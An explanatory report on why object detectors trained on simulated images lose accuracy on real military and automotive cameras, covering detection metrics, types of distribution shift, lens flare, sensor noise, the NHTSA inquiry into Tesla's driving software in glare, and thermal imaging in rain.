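# From simulated images to battlefield sensors: distribution shift in military vision models

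## Simulated training images and the gap to real sensors

An object detector is a computer model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each one, and gives it a class (such as "truck" or "howitzer") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Armed forces want detectors for the cameras on drones, vehicles and fixed posts, to help soldiers keep track of their surroundings. Training a detector requires many labelled images, which are hard to get for military objects, so developers often generate them with software. Detectors trained on these simulated images usually lose accuracy on images from real cameras. Researchers call this loss the sim-to-real gap (also the reality gap or synthetic-to-real gap). It is a case of distribution shift, in which the training data differ statistically from the data the model is used on.

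### What a detector does and how researchers score it

Modern detectors are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers supply images together with the correct boxes and classes, called the "ground truth". The network produces its own boxes, a loss function turns the errors in class and position into a single number, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network to reduce that number. Developers usually start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on a smaller and more relevant set. Either way, training lowers the error on the training images, and good results on other images depend on their being similar to those.

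The first step in scoring a prediction is to measure how well its box fits the true box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a truck's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels, the combined area is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. The prediction is a true positive if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7 it is a false positive and the truck counts as missed, a false negative.

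Precision is the share of predictions that are right, TP / (TP + FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. Both depend on how confident a prediction must be before anyone counts it. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that the test images contain four trucks and that the detector returns five boxes. Ranked by confidence, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, they give:

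| Confidence | Matches a truck? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The detector never draws a box around one truck, so recall stops at 0.75. Average precision (AP) summarizes the table as the area under the precision-recall curve. By convention, the precision at each recall level is the highest the detector reaches at that level or above. Here it is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The scoring rules of COCO, a public image collection from Microsoft, have become the standard for detectors. They approximate this area by averaging the precision at 101 evenly spaced recall levels, as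 *Teaching Unknown Objects by Leveraging Human Gaze and Augmented Reality* (2023) describes, which also gives 0.69 in this example.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. mAP@50 uses a single IoU threshold of 0.50, and mAP@50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If the second box in the table is the shifted one from above, with an IoU of 0.67, and the other two correct boxes fit perfectly, the shifted box becomes an error at the six thresholds from 0.70 upwards. AP falls to 0.38 at those thresholds, and the average over all ten is about 0.50. This is almost 0.2 lower than the AP at the 0.50 threshold, although the detector found the same trucks. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) uses "mAP" for the mean over classes, while *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses it for the average over IoU thresholds.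 mAP values from different papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers don't specify which definition they use.

AP is useful for comparing algorithms, but according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* it gives little information about the absolute performance of a particular configuration. Users have to pick a confidence threshold, and the AP of 0.69 doesn't show how the detector in the table performs at the one they pick. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector finds two of the four trucks, with one false alarm. At 0.50 it finds three, also with one false alarm.

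### Why armed forces simulate, and how

In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (2024), Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation, give the military reasons for using simulated data. Secrecy restricts access to real data, and recordings of an adversary's equipment are scarce. New paint, camouflage, upgrades and changes of doctrine also alter how vehicles look, so even a large dataset may not represent the next mission. Collecting data in battle is also dangerous. Kelsey Atherton, in a 2019 article for C4ISRNET, a defence-technology news site, pointed out that fighting often starts without warning and that sensors on a battlefield are themselves targets. Ukraine is the notable exception to this scarcity of data, with its large stock of wartime drone footage.

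Simulated images can also be labeled automatically, whereas someone has to draw every box on real photographs. In *Meta-Sim*, Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019) write a renderer as a function R(s) = (x, y), which takes a description s of a scene and returns both the image x and its labels y. Since s already includes the position of each vehicle, the renderer can calculate the correct box. Heslinga and colleagues note, however, that while adding viewing angles is fairly easy, adding camouflage types can be laborious.

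Developers make synthetic data in three main ways: 3D rendering, compositing and generative models. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) use this division in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, their review for TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI).

To render an image, an artist or a program places a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene and lights it, and software computes the view from a virtual camera. Some simulators model the physics of light or heat closely, and others run on game engines such as Unreal Engine. The TNO group used Blender, a 3D graphics package, to place models of military vehicles in front of 360-degree panoramas that also supply the sunlight.

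Compositing means pasting objects into real scenes. The background then has the flaws of a real sensor but the pasted object does not, so the detector may learn the mismatch instead of the object. For sonar, the TNO group simulated more than 1,000 views of two dummy munitions, inserted them into real seabed recordings and trained a classifier on the result. On spatial sonar images, the classifier did almost as well with real targets as with simulated ones. When the researchers presented the data as frequency spectra, it did much worse with the real targets. The test included only 87 images of real targets, but it suggests that the size of the gap depends on the information the model uses as well as on the simulator.

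Generative models are networks trained on many existing images to produce new ones. They can make a whole picture from a text prompt, insert an object into a photograph, or translate a colour photograph into something that resembles a thermal image. Kar and colleagues observed in 2019 that it was still difficult to get exact ground-truth labels from such models, and that translation avoids this problem only by leaving the scene's layout unchanged. The models also make errors that a renderer would not. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) gives two-headed fish and faceless humans as examples and calls the resulting loss the "quality gap".

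*Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026), a civilian study, measures how well detectors trained on synthetic data find hands and the objects they hold in video from body-worn cameras. Detectors trained only on synthetic data scored 30 to 40 percent AP lower than those trained on real data, depending on the dataset. For military vehicles, Heslinga and colleagues trained a detector on simulated images of 15 vehicle types and tested it on 449 real photographs. It reached an mAP of about 0.34, which they considered insufficient for practical deployment. This result is harder to interpret because there is no equally large set of real training photographs for comparison, so one cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from simulation and how much from the difficulty of telling 15 similar vehicles apart.

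### Distribution shift, stated formally

Write x for an image and y for its correct boxes and classes. A simulator, with the settings that its users choose, produces pairs (x, y) with some probability p_sim(x, y). A camera in the field produces them with another probability, p_real(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ. Training lowers the average loss under p_sim, while the user cares about the average loss under p_real. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, connect the two averages with a short piece of algebra. With h for the detector and ℓ for the loss, it reads:

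average over p_real of ℓ(h(x), y) = average over p_sim of ℓ(h(x), y) × p_real(x, y) / p_sim(x, y)

The fraction on the right is a weight. Simulated images that are common in reality count for more, and those that rarely occur count for less. If a simulator produces everything the camera can, but in the wrong proportions, reweighting could in principle correct the mismatch. In practice the weights are unknown, because estimating them requires labelled real data. If real images contain something the simulator never produces, such as a sensor effect it leaves out, p_sim is zero for those images and the fraction is undefined. Reweighting the simulated images cannot supply what is missing.

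The joint probability p(x, y) can be written as p(y|x) p(x) or as p(x|y) p(y). Kouw and Loog derive three simple kinds of distribution shift by letting one factor change while the other stays fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of images, while the right answer for any given image stays the same. The TNO simulations place the camera 10 to 100 metres from the vehicle. Vehicles look much smaller in images from a drone filming at 400 metres, but a howitzer should still be labelled as a howitzer.

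Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, is a change in p(y), the frequency of the classes, while each class still looks the same. The TNO set has 800 images of every vehicle type, but on a supply route, trucks might outnumber howitzers a hundred to one. A detector trained on equal numbers of each will tend to report too many howitzers there.

Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same image needs a different label. For example, a simulator might label armoured recovery vehicles, which are often built on a tank chassis, as tanks, while the army using the detector counts them as engineering vehicles. Every recovery vehicle that the detector labels a tank is then an error, even if the images themselves have not changed. Unlabelled field images cannot reveal this problem, and Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to it is impossible without labelled ones.

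Real cases tend to be mixtures, and Kouw and Loog say that learning from these will often be impossible unless the two kinds of data are related in some way that a method can exploit. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) adds a case that fits cameras rather well, an unknown distortion of the input, where the scene is the same but the equipment has altered the picture. If the distortion destroys detail, p(y|x) changes as well. A six-pixel blob that can only be a truck in a clean render might be a truck or a warm rock in a noisy thermal image.

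### Content gap and appearance gap

The formal types do not identify which part of the simulator a developer should fix, so for that purpose researchers more often classify differences by where they arise in the making of the image. The content gap is the difference in what the scene contains, including which objects occur, how many there are, and their poses and surroundings. The appearance gap is the difference in how that scene looks once recorded, including texture, colour, lighting and any effects of the sensor.

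Most early work assumed that the problem was the appearance of simulated images, but Kar and colleagues argued in 2019 that their content matters too. Their example was Virtual KITTI, a synthetic driving dataset that engineers and artists matched to real recordings from Karlsruhe. However good its graphics, it would represent Tokyo poorly, because Tokyo has heavier traffic and many more high-rise buildings. A military simulator would have the same problem if it showed tanks fully visible in the open when the real ones stand under trees with half the hull covered.

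*Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (Prakash, Debnath and colleagues, 2020) tested the content and appearance gaps separately and found that a remedy for one can fail to help with the other, or make results worse. The experiments used simple scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The score was the share of true spatial relations, such as "cube left of sphere", that appeared among the model's top 20 guesses. In one experiment, the training and test scenes had the same colours and textures but differed in the number and placement of objects. Matching the content raised the score from 0.76 to 0.996, while matching the appearance made results worse. In the other experiment, only colours and textures differed. Matching the appearance raised the score from 0.339 to 0.938, while matching the content brought no significant gain. Both the training and test scenes were computer-generated,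 so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence of what would happen with real cameras.

Another way to isolate appearance is to hold the content fixed. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) describes a dataset that pairs real images with exact rendered copies of the same scenes, so any difference between a photograph and its copy comes from rendering and recording.

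### The imaging chain

Between the scene and the detector, the picture passes through several stages, and each can contribute to the appearance gap:

1. Scene: objects and ground reflect light or, for a thermal camera, also give off heat radiation of their own.
2. Atmosphere: air, haze, dust and rain absorb and scatter part of the radiation on its way.
3. Optics: the lens forms the image and adds blur, distortion and stray light.
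4. Sensor: pixels turn the radiation into electrical signals, with noise, and with a ceiling above which they saturate.
5. Camera processing: electronics adjust brightness, contrast and sharpness. Many thermal cameras apply automatic gain control (AGC), which stretches each scene's range of values to fill the display range.
6. Video link: an encoder compresses the video, and a radio link may lose parts of it.
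7. Detector: software resizes the frame to the input size of the network, which returns boxes, classes and confidence scores.

A typical game-engine renderer goes straight from step 2 to step 7. It models the scene in detail and the atmosphere roughly, often as simple fog, then projects the result through an ideal pinhole onto a noiseless grid of pixels. Game engines offer lens flare, film grain and motion blur, but these are visual effects for players, and they are not based on a particular camera's lens or sensor unless someone fits them to it.

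The TNO vehicle set shows the pattern, even though it was carefully designed for variety. It varies the background (100 panoramas), the distance, and the vehicle's orientation, subtype (up to seven per class), texture and configuration. These settings all describe the scene or the camera's position in it, and none covers the lens, noise, gain or compression.

Heslinga and colleagues mention several simulators that aim to produce physically accurate infrared images, and *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists realistic sensor models as one way to narrow the appearance gap. Adding a single missing stage may not be enough, though, because each stage works on the output of the one before. For instance, sun glare in the lens can cause the camera's exposure control to darken the whole frame, including a vehicle outside the glare.

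## Visible-light cameras: lens flare and sensor noise

Lens flare is stray light from a bright source, such as the sun or a headlight, that reaches the camera's sensor by a path the lens designer did not intend. Sensor noise is random variation in the values that pixels record, even when the scene does not change. Unlike motion blur, both affect a camera that is standing still. Stray light also adds noise of its own.

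### How flare forms

A camera lens is a stack of glass elements, and each surface reflects a small part of the incoming sunlight back towards the scene. A small share of that light reflects again off a surface nearer the front and travels towards the sensor. It lands away from the direct image of the sun, usually out of focus, and forms a faint spot called a ghost. *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023), a survey, describes the usual ghost as a polygon in the shape of the aperture, with a colour that depends on the light source and the lens coating.

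Any two surfaces can make a ghost. A lens with n elements has 2n surfaces and so n(2n − 1) pairs, a formula from *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020). A typical modern camera has about five elements, which give 45 pairs, and a zoom lens with 15 elements would have 435. *Toward Real Flare Removal* (2023) adds two commonly overlooked reflections, from the camera's protective glass and the infrared-blocking glass at the sensor.

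Modern lens coatings reflect less than 1 percent of the light at each surface. *ISETHDR* (2024), which presents a simulated dataset of high-contrast driving scenes, notes that two reflections therefore leave less than one ten-thousandth of the light (0.01 × 0.01). That can still be a lot of light if the source is as bright as the sun. Suppose, for illustration, that the sun's disc is 100,000 times as bright as the ground. A ghost with one ten-thousandth of the sun's light would be ten times as bright as the ground if it were the same size as the sun's image, and a tenth as bright as the ground if it spread over a hundred times that area.

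The rest of the flare comes from scatter. Dust, scratches, grease, worn coatings and the edge of the aperture all send some of the light off course. Scratches produce streaks that start at the light source, the aperture edge produces spikes, and fine dirt spreads a haze, called veiling glare, over much of the frame. The haze adds light to dark and bright areas alike, which lowers the contrast between them.

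Lens hoods and coatings weaken flare, but according to *Flare7K* (2022), hardware cannot prevent flare from fingerprints, dust and wear on the front of the lens. A camera that has spent a week on a dirt road will probably show more of this flare than it did on the test bench.

### Adding flare to simulated images

A pinhole renderer computes each pixel by following a straight line from the scene through a single point. The model has no lens to reflect or scatter light, so a bright source cannot cause flare elsewhere in the frame. Many renderers also cap brightness at the display's white, so the sun and a white wall both come out at 255 on the usual 8-bit scale. Anyone adding flare afterwards has to guess how bright the source was.

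The cheapest remedy is to paste flare onto the finished picture. Early methods blended in fixed textures along the line from the light source to the image centre, as *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) describes. Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, add sun glare to South African dashcam footage with a short formula:

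new value = old value + β × 255 × exp(−½ (d/r)²), clipped to the range 0 to 255

Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the flare, r is about 0.3 times the image diagonal, and β is about 0.6. The program picks the centre at random in the upper part of the frame. The formula adds 153 grey levels at the centre, so any pixel there that was above 102 turns pure white.

Pasting flare onto finished images is fast and requires no knowledge of the lens. It suited the team's purpose, which was to train models that clean up images, but it is less suitable for training a detector. The flare has no connection to the sun's position or the shadows in the scene. Finished images store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so adding grey levels is not the same as adding light. The camera's exposure does not adjust to the added flare. The pasted glow is also perfectly smooth, whereas real stray light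 makes an image noisier.

Tracing rays through a model of the lens solves most of these problems. The program splits the light at every surface into a transmitted and a reflected part and records where the reflections land, so ghosts move correctly when the camera turns. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* calls physical lens simulation the current standard. But driving simulators have been slow to adopt detailed lens models. In *SOLAS*, Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025) describe a gap in how these simulators model lens aberrations. They added the aberrations by passing simulated fisheye images through a model of a two-element lens.

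Ray tracing requires the curvature, spacing and coating of every surface, which manufacturers rarely publish. Simple ray tracing also leaves out diffraction, the bending of light at edges that produces spikes and many streaks. *ISETHDR* models diffraction with wave optics. It multiplies the wavefront of an ideal lens by a map of the aperture's shape, dust and scratches, and uses the result to compute how each point of light spreads. It simulates scatter but not ghosts, because the light from any one pair of surfaces is so faint. Leaving out ghosts seems safer for headlights than for the sun. Whichever method developers use, a fixed model describes one lens in one state of cleanliness, so they would also have to vary the dirt.

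### The Poisson-Gaussian noise model

Light arrives as photons. A pixel converts some of them into electrons and collects these during the exposure. Because photons arrive at random, the number of electrons varies from one exposure to the next. It follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average typically varies by about √100 = 10. This is shot noise. The electronics that read out the pixel add read noise, which is roughly Gaussian with a mean of zero and a constant variance. The two are independent, so their variances add:

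noise variance = signal electrons + (read noise)²

*SNIC* (2025) uses this model to add realistic noise to clean raw images. It divides each pixel's value I by a conversion factor a to get a photon count, then draws a random number from the Poisson distribution with that mean. It multiplies this number by a and adds Gaussian noise of variance b. The result has variance a × I + b, which is the same formula in the camera's own units. Developers can measure a and b for each camera, colour channel and sensitivity setting.

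How well the model fits depends on the camera. In the *SNIC* tests, it was highly accurate for high-performance Sony sensors. For iPhone sensors, the synthetic noise was closer to the real noise when the researchers replaced the Gaussian term with frames recorded in darkness. *Dark Noise Diffusion* (2025) likewise describes signal-independent noise as extremely hard to model. This noise matters most in dim scenes, where there are few signal electrons.

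In the model, veiling glare lowers both contrast and signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pixel on a vehicle collects 100 electrons, a pixel on the ground beside it collects 50, and the read noise is 3 electrons. The contrast (object minus background, divided by background) is 50/50 = 1.0. The noise on the vehicle pixel is √(100 + 9) = 10.4 electrons, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about 9.6. If veiling glare adds 300 electrons to each pixel, the contrast falls to (400 − 350)/350 = 0.14. The vehicle still contributes 100 electrons, but the noise rises to √(400 + 9) = 20.2 electrons, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 4.9.

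If a developer instead pastes a smooth veil of 300 onto the image without glare, the noise stays as it was:

| | No glare | Real glare | Pasted glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object / background (electrons) | 100 / 50 | 400 / 350 | 400 / 350 |
| Contrast | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Noise on the object (electrons) | 10.4 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Object signal over noise | 9.6 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The pasted veil matches the real one in contrast but not in noise. A network can learn to subtract a constant offset, which recovers the original image from the pasted version. Subtracting the offset from the real version restores the contrast to 1.0 but leaves the noise at 20.2. A detector trained and tested on pasted veils may therefore look more robust than it is. If the glare saturates a pixel, no processing can recover the lost contrast.

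Glare should also affect small or distant objects more. The vehicle and the ground differ by 50 electrons, and glare raises the noise on that difference from √(109 + 59) = 13.0 to √(409 + 359) = 27.7, which lowers the ratio of difference to noise from 3.9 to 1.8. Averaging over N pixels improves this ratio by a factor of √N. In the glare, the ratio would still be 36 for a vehicle that covers 400 pixels, but 3.6 for one that covers four.

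### Why noise belongs in the raw image

A colour sensor usually records only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. In this raw image, pixel values are proportional to the amount of light, and the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in its neighbours, as *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) notes. The camera's processing then removes both properties.

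Demosaicing fills in each pixel's missing colours from nearby pixels. Suppose it computes a missing green value as the mean of four green neighbours, each with independent noise of 10 units. The new value has noise of 5 units and a correlation of 0.5 with each of those neighbours, so fine grain turns into small blotches. Sharpening amplifies noise, and a simple filter that doubles each pixel and subtracts the mean of its four neighbours makes independent noise about 2.1 times as strong. The camera also brightens shadows more than highlights, which amplifies the noise in the shadows. Compression discards some of the grain and can leave blocky patterns in its place.

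If a developer adds grain to the finished picture, the grain goes through none of these steps, and the detector trains on noise that real cameras do not produce. Even adding noise to the raw image may not be enough. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) argues that the processing settings also change the noise distribution, so its simulation varies them. According to *Making the Discrete Continuous*, most computer graphics and generative AI methods do not fully account for the noise sources of ordinary camera sensors.

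### Measured effects on detectors

Researchers have mostly measured how well software removes flare from pictures. Papers often show flare's effect on detectors only through a few examples, without scores. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources* (2023), the detector YOLOv5 missed a chair and a motorcycle behind streaks and mistook ghosts for a car and a traffic light. In examples from *FlareX* (2025), a detector missed some bicycles behind flare and labeled others as motorcycles.

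Even the test data for sun glare are weak. GLARE, a public dataset, contains 2,157 dashcam images of traffic signs from the Orlando area. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found that the glare is mostly in the sky and not on the signs. Only one sign per image is labeled, even where several are visible. Correct detections of the others would count as false positives, so a detector's precision on this dataset would mean little.

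Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) made more careful measurements in *PaniCar*, prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas on autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on, and ran four common detectors on every frame. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, and the scores from three detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD) sometimes fell below 0.4. SSD's score was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on. Footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone showed similar dips.

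The confidence scores dipped in time with the flashing. With one set of blue lights, they rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lights measured. The dips were deeper in darkness. In recordings from five metres away as daylight faded, the lowest confidence from Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the dark. Scores also varied with the type of light. With blue lights, the same detector found the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90 percent of frames, but with red and blue lights a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

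Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, did not make up for the losses. Existing flare-removal methods made the pictures look better but did not help the detectors much and were too slow for driving. The team got better results by combining a flare filter, a detector retrained on images with artificial emergency lights, and the original detector. For two of the detectors, this raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33.

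These results are limited because they describe confidence rather than AP, and because the controlled recordings used only a few cars. The team attributes the drop to flare, but flashing lights also tint the car's paint and can shift the camera's exposure, and switching the lights on and off does not separate these effects. The researchers also had no access to Tesla's own detector.

*Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested robots that map obstacles with a depth sensor at three levels of glare. With standard processing, as glare increased, the false-obstacle rate rose from 0.009 to 0.168 to 0.432, and the share of successful runs fell from 100 to 81.5 to 28.6 percent. When the software suppressed unreliable depth readings, 91.4 percent of runs succeeded even at the worst level. This suggests that much of the harm comes from treating bad readings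 as good ones, although the experiment did not test an object detector.

*A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) directly tests the effect of modelling sensor noise when training on simulated images and testing on real ones, although it uses an unusual sensor that registers single photons. Compared with rendered scenes plus shot noise alone, a full noise model raised accuracy on real images by 11, 28 and 56 percentage points at three successively darker light levels. Most of the gain came from modelling dark counts, which are signals that a pixel produces without any light. The pattern of these counts across the sensor also mattered. Spreading the same average number evenly over all pixels lowered accuracy at 0.15 lux (less than the light of a full moon) from 93.75 to 73.44 percent.

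In a related task, labeling every pixel, the network scored almost as well on real images as on simulated ones at 5 lux (93.1 against 94.2 on a 100-point scale of overlap). When objects partly hid one another, both scores fell to between 52 and 55, so the remaining difficulty came from the content of the scene rather than the step from simulation to reality. The accuracies in the noise test are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests small test sets. The effect in that test should also be much smaller for an ordinary camera in daylight. For ordinary cameras in low light, *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) reports that a more detailed noise simulation improved a detector's mAP@50:95 by 62 percent in the best case.

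None of these experiments used military vehicles or military cameras, so the evidence comes from driving and robotics data. The effects should have the same direction on military cameras, because the optics are the same, but their size may differ. A drone camera pointed at the ground rarely has the sun in view, while a camera on a fixed post facing west will have it in view every clear evening. Long zoom lenses also have more surfaces that can produce ghosts. *Flare7K* mentions the risk that aircraft-tracking software follows a bright spot of flare instead of the aircraft.

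### The US investigation of Tesla's driving software

Since 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) performs in glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

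NHTSA's summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the warning system in June 2024. The company's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

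Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates its cameras' degradation in glare. If this means that the network works on raw sensor values, it could well help, because raw images preserve a wider range of brightness. *Making the Discrete Continuous* cites research in which training on raw images improved detection in low light. But raw values already contain the shot noise from stray light, and saturated pixels are saturated there too, so the technique seems unlikely to eliminate the problem in strong glare.

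On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, this is often the last step before a recall, and the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency is also examining six more crashes that may be related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters.

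In July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a long list of questions with answers due by 12 August. It asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare and dust. Outside researchers lack figures like these, but Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential. By early December 2026 there were no news reports that Tesla had issued a recall, that NHTSA had closed the case or that a reply had been published, so the investigation appears to be still open.

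## Thermal cameras: rain, heat contrast and image processing

A thermal camera forms an image from heat radiation, usually in the long-wave infrared (LWIR) band from about 8 to 14 micrometres. It needs no sunlight or lamp, so it works at night. Contrast comes from differences in temperature, which change with the weather. The camera's electronics then rescale that contrast before the image reaches an object-detection model. A simulator therefore has to get both the heat and the electronics roughly right.

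### The thermal imaging equation

Most uncooled thermal cameras contain a microbolometer, a grid of tiny heat-sensitive plates, one for each pixel. Incoming radiation warms a plate, the warming changes its electrical resistance, and a circuit reads out the change, as *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) explains. The radiation comes from the object, from surroundings that the object reflects, and from the air in between:

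L = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × L_refl] + (1 − τ) × B(T_air)

L is the radiance, the radiation arriving from one direction within the camera's band. B(T) is the radiance of a perfect emitter at temperature T, given by Planck's law. Emissivity, ε, is the fraction of B(T) that a real surface emits. An opaque surface also reflects a fraction 1 − ε of the radiance L_refl that falls on it. Transmission, τ, is the fraction of radiation that passes through the air to the camera. Air that absorbs radiation also emits it, and the last term, the path radiance, is this emission. This version of the equation assumes that the air has a single temperature and absorbs much more than it scatters.

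A protective window in front of the lens blocks some of the scene's infrared radiation and emits some of its own. For one small commercial camera with a window transmission of 0.80, *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that omitting the window from the temperature calculation shifts the result by about 1 K.

Over a few degrees, radiance rises almost linearly with temperature, so we can use temperatures in place of radiances. Suppose a vehicle is at 20 °C, the ground is at 15 °C, the air is at 10 °C, both surfaces are near-perfect emitters and τ is 0.6. The vehicle then appears to be at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 °C and the ground at 13 °C. Path radiance adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out of the difference. The apparent difference is 3 K, which is τ times the true difference of 5 K.

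### What rain changes

Rain lowers the transmission, τ. If every metre of rain removes the same fraction of the radiation, τ falls exponentially with distance, so a path with τ = 0.6 over one kilometre has τ = 0.36 over two. Wang, Wang and Xu (2015) used Mie theory, which describes how spheres scatter light, to calculate the loss for a long-wave infrared laser, and found that it grew with the rain rate. They also concluded that tracing individual photons is more accurate than the exponential law because it accounts for scattered light. The camera maker FLIR, in *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?*, tells customers that its cameras work through light rain but over shorter distances.

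Field measurements of this loss in rain are scarce, and the loss is difficult to measure even without rain. *Contrast transmission predictions versus far-infrared imager measurements for low-altitude horizontal paths* (Watkins and Dutro, 1994) describes two rounds of tests by the US Army Research Laboratory. In 1988, the measured contrast transmission was only about half of what LOWTRAN7, a standard atmospheric model, predicted. In 1990, the team compared the apparent temperatures of a target board 1.8 metres square at 1.6 and 0.1 kilometres, and the results agreed very well with the model. The 1988 mismatch may therefore have come from the measurement, so a disagreement between a simulator and a field trial does not necessarily mean that the simulator is wrong.

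Rain also changes surface temperatures. On a dry, sunny day, steel, soil and leaves heat up at different rates. Rain clouds block sunlight, while running water and evaporation bring exposed surfaces closer to the same temperature. An unheated vehicle could then be nearly invisible against wet ground. This prediction is based on the physics of heat transfer, and there seem to be no published measurements of how much or how quickly the temperatures converge.

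Rain can increase the contrast of objects that produce their own heat. Krišto, Ivasic-Kos and Pobar filmed people on winter nights for *Thermal Object Detection in Difficult Weather Conditions Using YOLO* (2020), and the people generally stood out more in heavy rain than in clear weather. The contrast still varied a lot within a single rainy day. In one recording, the ground around a person looked about as warm as the person. By the same reasoning, a vehicle with a running engine should keep much of its contrast in rain, while one parked for hours may not.

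Thermal contrast also depends on the viewing angle. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) discusses thermal crossover, when the background warms to about the same temperature as the object. A camera on the ground often has the dark horizon behind its target, whereas a drone's camera points down at terrain with much less contrast. The drone's camera therefore has less contrast to lose when rain evens out the temperatures.

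In *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024) placed single water drops in front of a visible-light camera and a thermal camera, both mounted behind a car windshield. Water is transparent to visible light, so a drop bends the light and blurs part of the picture. The team treated water as opaque in long-wave infrared (LWIR). On that assumption, a drop close to the thermal camera's lens blocks a little of the light from the whole view without blurring it.

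The measurements fit that account. With drops larger than about 3 mm, the visible-light detector's confidence in a pedestrian fell below the 80 percent threshold, while the thermal detector's confidence did not change at any drop size. The thermal image's sharpness did not change either. Responsivity, the change in camera output per degree of change in the scene, fell to about 90 percent with a drop of about 6 mm. The lens opening is 13.6 mm wide, so a 6 mm drop would cover about 19 percent of it face on, and less on a slanted window.

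Jobert and colleagues conclude that thermal detection remains reliable whatever the rain. This claim is broader than their evidence from single drops and a warm pedestrian, and they work for the makers of the sensor and the windshield. They also sprayed the windshield with water, which lowered the thermal contrast only slightly, but they did not test an unbroken film of water. If water is opaque to the thermal camera, such a film would block the scene entirely, and the camera would detect only the film's own thermal radiation.

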